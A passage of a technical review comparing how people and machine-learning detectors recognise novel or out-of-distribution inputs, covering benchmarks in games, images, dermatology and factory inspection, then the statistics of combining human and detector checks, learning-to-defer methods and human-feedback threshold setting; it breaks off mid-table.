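For example, if hitting only two of eight reachable objects would make a slow-falling pig drop, 75% of the targets are uninformative. The first part of the difficulty score adds up this share for each shot, up to and including the first shot that could reveal the change, then divides the total by the number of birds. With four birds and a change that the first shot could reveal, this part is 0.75/4, or about 0.19. If no target can reveal the change on the first shot but half can on the second, it is (1 + 0.5)/4, or about 0.38. The second part is the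 number of shots an intelligent player would waste before seeing the change, also divided by the number of birds. Pinto and colleagues averaged the two parts and sorted the levels into easy, medium and hard.

All 20 players detected the slower-falling pigs in the easy version, and none did in the hard version, where the arrangement of the blocks gave them fewer chances to see the pigs fall. Players also detected bouncy wood and tougher stone most often in easy levels and least often in hard ones. The number of shots they needed mostly rose with difficulty, although for stone it was lower in medium levels than in easy ones. Some players fired extra shots to confirm that the stone had changed, and others did not notice the change.

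The players knew that they were looking for something different, so their failures were not cases of inattentional blindness. All 15 levels contained a change, so the published results give a hit rate but no false-alarm rate on ordinary levels. Pinto and colleagues tested only people, because no AI system built to detect such changes in Angry Birds was publicly available. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a machine would have done better. Their difficulty score, however, does not depend on who is playing. For example, neither a person nor a machine can detect that pigs fall more slowly if no pig falls.

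## Tests of people and machines on the same unfamiliar inputs

In most studies that give people and machines the same unfamiliar inputs, both must label each input. These studies therefore measure whether the labels are correct, but a correct label does not show whether the person or machine recognised the input as new. Three studies come closer to measuring that recognition, using everyday objects outside a known list, skin conditions absent from the training data, and defective factory products.

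### Everyday objects outside a known list

*Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) compared a detector with people on near OOD. It used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, such as turtle, sunflower and bus, none of which are in CIFAR-10. The detector used a *vision transformer*, a type of image classifier, trained first on the large ImageNet-21k collection and then on one of the two CIFAR sets. It scored each picture by Mahalanobis distance.

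No standard human benchmark for near-OOD detection existed at the time, so Fort and colleagues tested themselves. A program showed 20 pictures at a time, drawn from both sets with equal probability, and the tester clicked every picture that belonged to one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Three sessions in April 2021 covered 3,780 pictures. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

| Known classes | New classes | Detector | Human testers |
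|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 98.5 | 95.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 96.2 | not tested |

The human score is close to the detector's 96.2%, but the two scores come from different tasks. The detector scored 96.2% on the harder task of telling 100 known classes from ten new ones. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that their own task was easier because they had to remember only ten classes. The detector scored 98.5% on that task.

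Even 98.5% and 95.9% are not directly comparable, because the detector gave every picture a score while the testers only clicked or did not click. Yes-or-no answers give a single point on the curve of hit rate against false-alarm rate. If straight lines join that point to the two ends of the curve, the area underneath is

(hit rate + 1 − false-alarm rate) / 2.

For yes-or-no answers, the AUROC is usually calculated as the average of the accuracy on new pictures and the accuracy on known ones. If Fort and colleagues calculated the human AUROC this way, the testers' average accuracy was 95.9%. The detector had a false-alarm rate of 6.9% when it caught 95% of the new pictures, so its average accuracy at that threshold was 94.1%, slightly below the testers'.

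The testers' accuracy can also be converted to an AUROC. Suppose they had rated how unfamiliar each picture looked, and their ratings for known and new pictures followed normal distributions with equal spread. Their average accuracy of 95.9% would then imply an AUROC of at least 99.3%, slightly above the detector's. The detector's apparent lead may come entirely from the difference in response format.

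The test was too informal to settle whether people or machines are better. The testers were researchers who already knew the datasets, and Fort and colleagues do not claim that the testers' score is the best people can achieve. Some of the errors also come from mislabelled images. CIFAR-10's test set includes a fox labelled as a cat and a kangaroo labelled as a deer, so a tester who correctly didn't click on the fox would lose a point.

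The task was to decide whether a familiar object belonged to a short list of classes. The testers had known sunflowers and turtles since childhood, and the classifier had probably been trained on images of many similar objects in ImageNet-21k. CLIP is a closer match to the testers' position because it needed only class names and no training on the two CIFAR sets. Given only the ten CIFAR-10 names, it had an AUROC of 89.2%. Adding the names of the 100 new classes raised this to 94.7%.

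Having examples of the new classes in advance similarly helped the vision transformer. On the harder task, one labelled picture from each new class raised its AUROC from about 96% to 98.7%, and ten raised it to 99.5%.

### Skin conditions absent from training

In the 2019 skin contest, the dermatologists practised on 90 training images. They then classified test images, including some of "not trained" conditions, in rounds of 30 and gave 2,460 answers in total. Nobody told them how common each diagnosis would be. The table gives the percentage of images that each group classified correctly.

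| True diagnosis | Dermatologists | All algorithms | Top three algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basal cell carcinoma | 70 | 80 | 91 |
| Mole | 56 | 76 | 76 |
| Melanoma | 62 | 58 | 70 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 65 | 31 | 62 |
| Not trained | 26 | 6 | 1 |

The top three algorithms beat the dermatologists on five of the eight diagnoses they were trained on, while the average algorithm beat them on only three. But the top three did worse than the average algorithm on untrained conditions, so being better at recognising known diseases evidently did not make them better at recognising when a disease was not one of the eight.

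The dermatologists' 26% has a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 35%, so their lead is unlikely to be chance. Combalia and colleagues also compared the groups by summary AUROC, which allows for false alarms. The dermatologists did better on that too, so their lead probably isn't just due to a greater willingness to choose "not trained". As the first section explained, a doctor could succeed by recognising eczema, so the result reflects both ordinary diagnosis and the ability to recognise novelty.

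The scoring rule may have contributed to the algorithms' failure. The contest ranked entries by their average accuracy across the nine categories, so the category for unknown conditions counted for only one-ninth of the score. But that category contained about a quarter of the test images (2,047 of 8,238), according to *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification*.

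An algorithm that improved from 1% to 26% on untrained conditions would have gained only 2.8 points overall. Its overall score would have fallen if the change had also lowered its results on the other eight diagnoses by more than about 3.1 points on average. A team that wanted to win therefore had limited reason to use the "not trained" label. A clinic might have very different priorities, because a false cancer diagnosis can lead to an unnecessary biopsy.

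On the full test set, the top 25 algorithms gave the "not trained" label to 11% of the untrained images but only 2% to 8% of images with each trained diagnosis, which suggests that they had some weak information about novelty. Combalia and colleagues describe the 11% as similar to chance, since a random guess among nine categories is right one time in nine.

With the mix of trained diagnoses planned for the dermatologists' rounds, those figures give a false-alarm rate of about 4%. If unfamiliarity scores were normally distributed with equal spread, a hit rate of 11% at that false-alarm rate would mean an AUROC of about 65%. The algorithms' scores were therefore better than guesswork but far too poor to use as a safeguard. The hit rate was similarly low across kinds of untrained condition, from 10% for scars and inflammatory diseases to 14% for infections.

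### Rare tumours among ordinary cases

*Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings* (Anriot, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested physicians and machines on 1,117 cases, including rare and atypical tumours, without asking either group to identify the unfamiliar ones. In all, 652 physicians took 1,092 tests of 100 cases each. The machines were an older neural network and two versions of PanDerm, a large model pretrained on skin images.

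Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) reports that the test had nine diagnostic categories. The table shows each group's average accuracy.

| Group | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Physicians with more than 10 years' experience | 74.2% |
| PanDerm, image-only version | 72.2% |
| PanDerm, with clinical photographs and patient details | 66.3% |
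| All physicians | 65.9% |
| Physicians with less than one year's experience | 59.1% |
| Older neural network | 56.7% |

The experts averaged only two points higher than the best model, and scores varied considerably between tests, with a standard deviation of 5.7 points for the experts. If the experts' scores were normally distributed, about 36% of them would fall below the model's average. The experts' lead as a group is therefore weak evidence that any one expert would outperform the model.

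In HMP Global Learning Network's *Experienced Dermatologists Continue to Outperform Artificial Intelligence in Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, Luc Thomas, one of the study's senior researchers, calls earlier contests "kind of unfair to human beings" because they did not represent real consultations. The new test therefore included many growths other than melanomas and moles, some as rare as Merkel cell tumours.

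The rare tumours were not necessarily new to the most sophisticated model. Thomas says it was trained on about two million unselected images, which may have included some of these tumours. The overall accuracies also combine common and rare lesions, so a two-point lead could come from a large advantage on rare tumours or a small advantage on all lesions.

When the task was only to separate malignant from benign lesions, the image-only version of PanDerm had a *balanced accuracy* of 82%, which is the average of the shares of malignant and benign lesions it classified correctly. It was right on 94% of the benign lesions, so it must have recognised only about 70% of the malignant ones. Physicians caught more malignant lesions but raised more false alarms, and the most experienced physicians caught the most.

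PanDerm's accuracy fell from 72.2% to 66.3% when it was given extra information. Anriot and colleagues attribute part of the fall to covariate shift, because the clinical photographs were more complex than those used in training. The model still had to give a diagnosis, so the result shows that it handled unfamiliar photographs poorly, but not whether a detector could have flagged them.

*The art of diagnosing rare skin tumors* also reports that a neural network had limited performance on rare growths, and calls for better training data. The PanDerm results suggest that broader training can help, because the image-only version did far better than the older network in the same test. They do not show that a model with better training can recognise when a tumour is unlike anything it has learned.

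### Images from unfamiliar sources

Tschandl, Codella and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of the accuracy of human readers versus machine-learning algorithms*, studied covariate shift using an earlier skin-image contest. In it, 139 algorithms and 511 human readers sorted images into seven categories, all present in the training data.

Experts were 11.4% less accurate than the top three algorithms in the main comparison, but only 3.6% less accurate on images from sources not in the training data.

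This test measured whether the experts and algorithms handled the images correctly. The new sources were unfamiliar to the algorithms but not necessarily to the experts, who had learned from many patients outside the contest. The difference may also have been smaller because the images from new sources were easier, which would have raised both sides' scores and left less room for them to differ. The result is therefore weaker evidence of a machine failure than a comparison that changed only the camera would be.

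### Distorted pictures

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, object to using a machine's training data to define what is novel to people, because people have no finite training set. They instead measured novelty by how much each distortion lowered human accuracy in an existing dataset, in which people sorted pictures into 16 categories. The dataset covers 65 distortion conditions, including several strengths of blur, noise and reduced contrast, with four people in each condition.

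For each condition, Xu and colleagues converted accuracy p to its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which spreads out values close to 0% or 100%. They then calculated

Δ = (mean logit with distortion − mean logit without distortion) / s,

where s is the standard deviation of the logits for undistorted pictures. For example, suppose people recognise undistorted pictures with an average logit of 2.9, equivalent to about 95% accuracy, and s is 0.5. A distortion that lowers the average logit to 1.4, or about 80% accuracy, has a Δ of −3. This puts blur and noise on the same scale, although their physical settings have different units.

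Xu and colleagues grouped the conditions as reference, near-OOD, far-OOD and extreme-OOD. People did no better than guessing in the extreme group, so Xu and colleagues left it out when comparing people with models. The group names describe how hard a picture is for a person. In the usual machine-learning sense, all the distortions are covariate shift.

#### Do people and models make the same mistakes?

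Two observers can have the same accuracy but fail on different pictures. Xu and colleagues measured this partly with *error consistency*, which compares how often two observers are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two observers are each right on 80% of pictures and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, so their chance agreement is 68%. If they actually agree on 84%, their error consistency is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5. A second measure, *misclassification agreement*, is how often they choose the same wrong label when both are wrong.

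Models were usually more accurate than people on undistorted or lightly distorted pictures, but people often did better under heavy blur. For almost every model, people's errors matched each other more closely than they matched the model's, even when the model was about as accurate as the people.

Vision-language models such as CLIP had the most consistently human-like errors. Convolutional networks, an older design that builds up its analysis from small patches of the image, made more human-like errors than vision transformers under moderate distortion, but less human-like errors under severe distortion. Under heavy blur and noise, the error consistency between people and convolutional networks approached zero, meaning that their mistakes overlapped little more than they would by chance.

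The strength of a distortion affected the pattern of people's mistakes more than its type did. Under moderate distortion, people tended to fail on the same pictures and often gave the same wrong answer. Their errors became more individual under severe distortion. Averaging test results over all strengths can hide this change and misrepresent how similar a model is to people.

These comparisons tested whether people and machines labelled pictures correctly, not whether they recognized them as unusual. Someone who mistakes a heavily blurred dog for a cat can still see that the picture is blurred. The difficulty people have in naming a picture is also an imperfect measure of how unfamiliar it is, because a purple dog would be unusual but easy to name. The study provides stronger evidence about whether people can predict a model's errors. A person who finds a blurred picture easy to name cannot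 assume that a convolutional network will classify it correctly.

#### Correct labels for unrecognisable images

Conversely, Borji (2026) found in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* that a model can confidently give the correct label to images that people can no longer recognise, though only five people took part in the human pilot. On the main network, output-based detectors flagged none of these images, while a Mahalanobis detector flagged all of them. On a small vision transformer, the Mahalanobis detector flagged only 43% to 50%.

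Whether the output-based detectors failed depends on their purpose. They were right to accept these images by Zhu and colleagues' criterion, because the classifier labelled the images correctly. If they were meant to flag images that look nothing like ordinary pictures, they missed every one. A person asked to check the classifier's label could not confirm it by looking at the image.

### Objects of the wrong size

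People may do worse than machines when a familiar object does not fit its surroundings. Eckstein, Koehler and colleagues compared how well people and neural networks found objects in pictures of scenes (*Humans, but Not Deep Neural Networks, Often Miss Giant Targets in Scenes*, 2017). People often missed an object that was much too large for the scene, while the networks did not.

A likely explanation is that people look for an object at the size they expect it to be. This helps in an ordinary kitchen, where a toothbrush is never as long as the worktop, but it makes people miss a toothbrush that is that long. Such misses resemble inattentional blindness, except that the person is searching for the object.

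The networks found the giant toothbrush, but that does not show that they recognised it as too big. If a network takes no account of an object's usual size, the toothbrush's size will not stop the network from finding it, but the network also cannot report that the size is odd. A person who does find the toothbrush is likely to notice immediately that something is wrong. The experiment is therefore evidence that machines can be better than people at finding misplaced objects, but not that they are better at recognising contextual anomalies.

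### Defects in factory products

In *MMAD*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested people and AI models on defects in industrial products. The benchmark has 39,672 multiple-choice questions about 8,366 images of 38 kinds of product. The questions cover whether an item is defective, the type and position of a defect, and the product itself. In the standard test, models that could accept several images also received a picture of a normal item for comparison.

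The human scores come from a much smaller test, with eight people and 177 examples. The table compares people's accuracy, in per cent, with that of GPT-4o, the model with the highest overall score in 2024.

| Question | Experts | Ordinary people | GPT-4o | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the item defective? | 95.2 | 86.9 | 68.6 | 50 |
| What type of defect is it? | 75.0 | 66.3 | 65.8 | 25 |
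| Where is the defect? | 92.3 | 85.6 | 55.6 | 25 |
| What is the product? | 86.1 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 25 |

GPT-4o identified the products more accurately than either group of people. It was much worse at deciding whether an item was defective and at locating the defect. The skin contest showed the same separation between classification and novelty recognition, although in this test both the people and the model had been told that a defect was possible.

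The first question has an advantage over the gorilla experiments because its score averages accuracy on normal and defective items, so somebody who called every item defective would score only 50%. If each group had equal rates of misses and false alarms, and its impressions of normal and defective items were normally distributed with equal spread, the scores would correspond to AUROCs of about 99% for experts, 94% for ordinary people and 75% for GPT-4o. These values are approximate because there were so few human examples.

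Contextual anomalies make up only part of the benchmark. One of its four image sources, with 1,566 images, includes "logical" anomalies, such as a bag containing the wrong number of screws. Each screw may be perfect, so an inspector has to know what the bag should contain. The other images mainly show physical flaws, which are closer to local artefacts. The human lead on contextual anomalies may therefore be larger or smaller than the overall lead.

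#### Results from newer models

Newer models have narrowed the gap with people on MMAD, but more on some questions than on others. *AD-Copilot* (2026) introduces a model designed to compare images of industrial products. Its average accuracy is higher than ordinary people's. It matches experts at naming the type of defect and surpasses them at describing defects and identifying products, but it still trails them at the two tasks an inspector must do first, deciding whether an item is defective and locating the defect.

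*MMR-AD* (2026), which tested general-purpose models on a different benchmark, concludes that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were not yet competent at finding industrial defects. Both models date from 2025, so the conclusion may not apply to newer models. Conventional detectors trained on the full set of examples for each product did better than the language-based model developed for the study.

This last result limits how far MMAD's findings apply to people and machines in general. A factory that makes the same part every day can train a detector on thousands of normal examples and does not need a model that can also discuss the part. Comparing inspectors with GPT-4o may therefore underestimate the best machine available for the job. For a new product with few examples, a general-purpose model like GPT-4o is a more relevant comparison.

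The human scores in this comparison have changed less than the machine scores. *Inspect Before You Decide* (2026) still uses the original human scores as its reference, and these come from only eight people. A claim that a new model has reached "human level" on MMAD therefore depends on how well those eight represent other inspectors.

The test format may also give people or machines an advantage they would not have in a factory. *RobustMAD* (2026) criticises the multiple-choice format because real inspection questions are often open-ended. A list of possible defects can tell both people and machines what to look for, as in Williams and colleagues' visibility check. Defects are also likely to be much rarer on a production line than in the benchmark, so the prevalence effect could make human inspectors miss a larger share of them than the test suggests.

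## When combining a detector and a person should help: calculations and algorithms

A person and a detector can make up for each other's errors if they err on different inputs. The benefit of combining them depends on which cases each one checks and how often both miss the same case.

### Three ways to divide the work

Suppose a person flags a share h_P of novel cases and f_P of ordinary ones, and a detector flags shares h_D and f_D. An organisation can act on every case that at least one of them flags (*either may flag*), or only on cases that both flag (*both must flag*). It can also let the detector choose which cases the person sees, and have the person decide whether each one is really novel (*the detector chooses*). The person's rates on these selected cases may differ from their usual rates, so the table lists them separately as h_S and f_S.

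| Arrangement | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Who can catch what the other missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either may flag | 1 − (1 − h_P)(1 − h_D) | 1 − (1 − f_P)(1 − f_D) | Both |
| Both must flag | h_P · h_D | f_P · f_D | Neither |
| The detector chooses | h_D · h_S | f_D · f_S | Neither |

The first two rows assume that the person's and the detector's errors are unrelated. Doctors and vets combine diagnostic tests in the same way. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs* gives these formulas for a blood test and a faecal test in sheep, with extra terms for related errors.

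When the detector chooses which cases the person sees, the person can overrule its false alarms but cannot catch its misses. The combined hit rate therefore cannot exceed the detector's own hit rate, h_D, so the detector should have a loose threshold. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* applies the same reasoning to tests for tropical diseases, recommending a highly sensitive test first and then a more specific, possibly more expensive one on the positives.

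### A worked example

Suppose the person catches 60% of novel cases and the detector 70%, each with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Suppose also that when the detector chooses which cases the person reviews, its flag makes the person more suspicious, so the person confirms 90% of the flagged novel cases but also 20% of the flagged ordinary ones. The last column of the table shows the hit rate the detector could reach alone if engineers moved its threshold to match the pair's false-alarm rate.

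| Arrangement | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Detector alone at that false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either may flag | 88% | 9.75% | 81% |
| Both must flag | 42% | 0.25% | 26% |
| The detector chooses | 63% | 1% | 44% |

The values in the last column hold if the detector's scores are normally distributed with equal spread for novel and ordinary cases. The detector's original hit and false-alarm rates then give a d′ of about 2.17, which is the distance between the two average scores in standard deviations. A false-alarm rate of 9.75% puts the threshold 1.30 standard deviations above the average ordinary score, so the hit rate is Φ(2.17 − 1.30), or 81%.

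*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) makes the usual comparison, between a human–AI team and the better of the two working alone. By that standard, the "either may flag" rule adds 18 points to the detector's 70%. The detector could gain 11 of those points without the person by accepting more false alarms, so under a stricter comparison, at equal false-alarm rates, the person adds only 7.

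With unrelated errors, all three arrangements still beat the detector alone, but their workloads differ. If ten cases in 10,000 are novel, the person must examine all 10,000 in the first two arrangements but only about 507 in the third. The "either may flag" arrangement also produces about 974 false alarms, compared with 25 when both must flag.

### When both miss the same cases

If some novel cases are hard for everybody, the person and the detector will tend to miss the same ones. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give a formula for how often two decision-makers are both wrong. Applied to misses, with m_P = 1 − h_P and m_D = 1 − h_D, the share of novel cases that both miss is

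m_P · m_D + ρ · √(m_P(1 − m_P) · m_D(1 − m_D)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. In the example this is 0.12 + 0.224ρ. The table shows the effect when either may flag.

| Correlation between misses | Pair's hit rate | Share of the detector's misses that the person catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 60% |
| 0.32 | 81% | 36% |
| 0.50 | 77% | 23% |
| 0.80 | 70% | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the pair does worse than the detector alone would with a looser threshold. The two options do equally well at a correlation of about 0.32. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the mechanism in medical tests, where a second test that tends to agree with the first is less sensitive among patients the first has missed. A person's overall hit rate is therefore a poor guide to how useful they are as a second check.

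The calculation still assumes that the detector and the person make false alarms independently. If their false alarms also correlate at 0.5, they flag many of the same ordinary cases, and the pair's false-alarm rate falls from 9.75% to about 7.4%. At that rate, the detector alone would catch 76% of unusual cases, compared with 77% for the pair. An organisation therefore needs to measure both correlations before deciding whether a second check is worth adding.

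The benefit of combining a detector and a person depends heavily on the mix of novel inputs. Suppose there are two equally common kinds, and the detector catches 95% of the first and 45% of the second. If the person catches 25% of the first and 95% of the second, the pair catches 97% overall. If the person instead catches 95% of the first and 25% of the second, the pair catches only 79%. In both cases, the detector's average hit rate is 70%, the person's is 60%, and their errors are unrelated within each kind. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (2025) describes a similar case in tests for the virus that causes COVID-19. Antibodies can take weeks to appear, and by then a test for the virus itself is likely to be negative, so antibody tests and virus tests tend to miss different patients.

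Nobody seems to have measured this correlation directly for novel inputs, but related tasks give some indication. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI system's plan was unsafe or its answer deceptive. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of two models. With a correlation of 0.41, the pair in the worked example would have a hit rate of 79%, slightly below the detector's 81%.

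*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) also found that people's forecasting errors were positively correlated with those of language models. Telling the models to correct human mistakes, argue the opposite or use different information did not reliably remove the correlation.

Related errors cause another problem if the person sees the detector's score before deciding. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses what happens when people treat an AI's signal as independent of their own, even though both rest partly on the same evidence. They count that evidence twice and become too confident. Recording the person's judgement before showing the score avoids this, but the person must then examine every case.

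### Learning to defer

In the arrangements so far, the detector checks for novelty regardless of how well the person performs. Deferral algorithms instead try to predict whether the person or the model will give the better answer. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced this approach as *learning to defer* and contrasted it with *rejection learning*, in which a model receives a fixed penalty each time it declines to answer.

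They describe a model that is unreliable on melanomas without pigment. Rejection learning would pass these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should answer despite its doubt. Madras and colleagues therefore train the model to minimise the total loss of the whole system,

Σ [(1 − s) · (model's loss) + s · (person's loss)],

where s is 1 for a case that the model defers and 0 for one it decides. If the person's loss is the same on every case, this reduces to rejection learning.

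Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, provide a practical way to train such a system. Engineers first collect examples that include the input x, the correct label and the expert's answer. They then give the classifier one extra output, "defer", alongside its K ordinary classes. For each example, training minimises

−log p(correct label | x) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] · log p(defer | x).

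The first term rewards the classifier for choosing the correct label. The second rewards it for deferring, but only on examples that the expert answered correctly. In use, the system defers whenever "defer" has the highest output.

Suppose the most likely label for some input has a 70% chance of being correct and the expert has a 90% chance of being right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the output for that label would be 0.7/1.9, or 0.37, and the output for "defer" would be 0.9/1.9, or 0.47, so the system would defer. If the expert were right only 60% of the time, the outputs would be 0.44 and 0.38, and the classifier would answer. Mozannar and Sontag prove that deciding by this comparison gives the fewest errors overall.

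Training both parts together also lets a simple classifier specialise. In one of their examples, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups, and the classifier can only separate classes with a straight line. If the classifier were trained alone, its line would be a compromise that fits neither group well. Training it with the option to defer means it can fit the smaller group well, because the expert can handle the larger one.

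### Why a deferral rule may fail on unfamiliar inputs

Mozannar and Sontag assume that training examples and later cases come from the same distribution. Their deferral rule learns where the expert outperforms the model on familiar inputs, but the training data provide no evidence about how either performs on unfamiliar ones.

The "defer" output is also a logit, so Hein and colleagues' theorem about overconfidence applies to a ReLU network that includes it. Far from the training data, one of the K + 1 outputs usually approaches 100%, but nothing in the training ensures that it is "defer". A rule based on experts' results with familiar diseases may also overestimate their help with unfamiliar ones. The dermatologists in the 2019 skin contest, for example, did much worse on conditions absent from the algorithms' training data than on melanomas.

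In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) compared two learned deferral methods with five methods that defer when the model's uncertainty passes a threshold. They used 101,442 photographs of the retina, about 3% of which showed glaucoma, an eye disease. If a method defers the right images, accuracy on the remaining ones should rise.

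The learned methods had problems even on familiar images. One mostly learned to defer images of glaucoma, whether or not the model would have classified them correctly. When Wundram and Baumgartner added noise, this method tended to defer images the model classified correctly and keep those it misclassified. The best uncertainty method was SWAG, which measures disagreement between several plausible versions of the network. It continued to work under both noise and blur.

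However, the noise and blur were artificial, and the study covered only two learned methods and one main dataset. None of the models acceptably classified photographs from a camera absent from the training data, so Wundram and Baumgartner saw no point in comparing the deferral rules on them. Deferring only the most doubtful cases helps little if the model is also unreliable on the rest.

#### Sending everything to a person

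According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), a system that must act on every input cannot have a guarantee against arbitrary changes in the data unless it makes assumptions about those changes. Allowing the system to abstain can avoid this limitation, but it may have to abstain very often.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) describes a model that uses weather and river flow to predict whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. The paper assumes penalties of 100 units for missing a warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for an expert review. A learned rule estimates the risk of an error from several signals, including the model's confidence, and a separate Mahalanobis detector raises that estimate for unfamiliar inputs.

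At ten other river stations, the model was wrong on 34% to 83% of days. Yu and colleagues warn that without the detector, the learned rule can wrongly classify an unfamiliar river as low-risk. The detector flagged every day at every station, so the system sent every day for review. With a perfect reviewer, this policy had the lowest cost at eight of the ten stations. A simple rule that deferred low-confidence predictions sent only 8% to 36% of days for review and never had the lowest cost.

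The detector correctly flagged the rivers as new but did not identify which days most needed review. When Yu and colleagues fixed the share of days that an expert could review, the system did almost no better than the simple confidence rule.

They also prove that deferring a group of cases raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on that group. On the original river, the model was right on 93% of the days that the learned rule deferred, so a simulated reviewer who was right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%. At the new stations, the model was right on only 17% to 66% of days, so even a mediocre reviewer could have helped. But the simulated reviewers were equally accurate everywhere, whereas a real expert might also do worse on an unfamiliar river.

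#### When the person changes

A person's accuracy can change even when the inputs stay the same. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) points out that earlier deferral methods assume constant human performance, although people tire. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) give the deferral rule a record of the expert's recent successes and failures so that the rule can adjust. This should help with fatigue, but a run of correct answers on familiar cases is weak evidence of how the expert will handle an unfamiliar one. Deferral can also change the expert's performance, because people miss fewer targets when targets appear in a larger share of the cases they see.

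Even without a deliberate shift, it is difficult to choose between the human's answer and the model's in each case. In tests by Shi and colleagues, a perfect rule for choosing would have reached 78% accuracy, compared with 65% for the model alone. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal and human–model pairing. The best rule for each was on average 0.3 points worse than always using whichever source was better overall.

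### Setting the threshold from human labels

People's answers can also improve the detector. Engineers usually set its threshold with ordinary examples alone, so they do not know how many novel inputs it will miss. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, use an expert's labels to adjust the threshold as cases arrive. The "false positives" in the title are misses, meaning novel inputs that the system accepts as familiar. The method keeps misses below a chosen limit, such as 5%, and keeps false alarms as low as that limit allows.

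At first, the expert checks every case. Once the system has a usable threshold, the expert checks all flagged cases and a random sample of the others, which is needed to estimate how many novel cases the detector misses. If the expert checks one in five unflagged cases, each novel case found in that sample counts as five. For example, if the expert finds 95 novel cases among the flagged ones and one in the sample, the detector has missed an estimated five of 100 novel cases, or 5%.

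After each case, the system chooses the threshold that flags the fewest cases while satisfying

estimated miss rate + safety margin ≤ limit.

The margin allows for chance and shrinks as the expert finds more novel cases. Vishwakarma and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the true miss rate stays within the limit at every step once the system has seen enough novel cases. The proof assumes that cases are independent, that the expert labels them correctly and that the source of novel inputs does not change.

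In tests with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the method kept misses below the 5% limit, while a fixed threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images far exceeded it. The proven margin can be too cautious in practice, so Vishwakarma and colleagues used one tuned on simulated coin tosses, which means the proof does not strictly cover their results.

The method needs many novel cases before it saves any work. In a simulation with a 5% limit, the expert had to check every case for some time before the system could accept any without review:

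| Share of cases that are novel | Cases checked before the first usable threshold |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1,770 |
| 10% | 3,549 |
| 5% | 7,054 |
| 2.5% | 14,167 |

Each row works out to about 354 novel cases. If one case in a thousand were novel, the expert would have to check roughly 354,000 cases first.

The guarantee also fails when a new kind of novelty appears. Vishwakarma and colleagues tested this by replacing digits, house numbers and textures with more varied pictures after 50,000 cases. Misses exceeded the limit until the system adapted. Using only the most recent novel cases made it adapt faster, but left too little data to find the best threshold. A more cautious version returned to checking everything as soon as it detected a change.

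Changing the threshold does not improve how well a detector's scores separate novel cases from ordinary ones, so *ASAT* (2025) uses the expert's labels to update both the threshold and the scoring function. This resembles outlier exposure, except that the sample outliers are novel inputs the system has actually received.

Both methods depend on the expert recognising novelty. Suppose the detector flags 900 of 1,000 novel cases, so its true miss rate is 10%. If the expert recognises 90% of the flagged cases but only 40% of those the detector missed, the expert's labels will give 810 hits and 40 misses. The estimated miss rate will be 4.7%, within the 5% limit, even though the true rate is twice the limit.

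## Experiments on people working with AI when inputs are unusual

The calculations in the previous section treated a person's hit rate as fixed. Working with an AI system can change it, because people may accept the system's answer without checking it, reject good advice or pay less attention to things the system does not point out. Most experiments on these effects used less unusual inputs than the detector benchmarks did.

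### Do people notice without help?

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested whether people make up for a model's weakness on unfamiliar cases. In two tasks, participants read a short profile of a defendant. They predicted whether the person would break the terms of pretrial release in one task, and whether the person would reoffend within two years in the other. In the third, they read a short online biography and chose the person's profession from five options, such as surgeon or teacher.

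Liu and colleagues created unfamiliar cases by training each model on only part of the data. The pretrial model was trained on defendants aged 25 or over and then tested on younger ones, and the reoffending model had a similar cut-off at 26. The biography model was trained on texts of at least 281 characters and then tested on shorter ones. The researchers chose these cut-offs to reduce the models' accuracy as much as possible, which gave people a good chance to outperform them.

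Each task had 1,296 paid online participants, who each judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. One group worked without AI help. Two groups saw the model's predictions and explanations only while practising, and three also saw them while deciding. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the unaided group and of the AI alone.

| Task | People, familiar cases | AI, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | AI, unfamiliar cases |
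|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking release terms | 60.9 | 68.4 | 55.9 | 55.0 |
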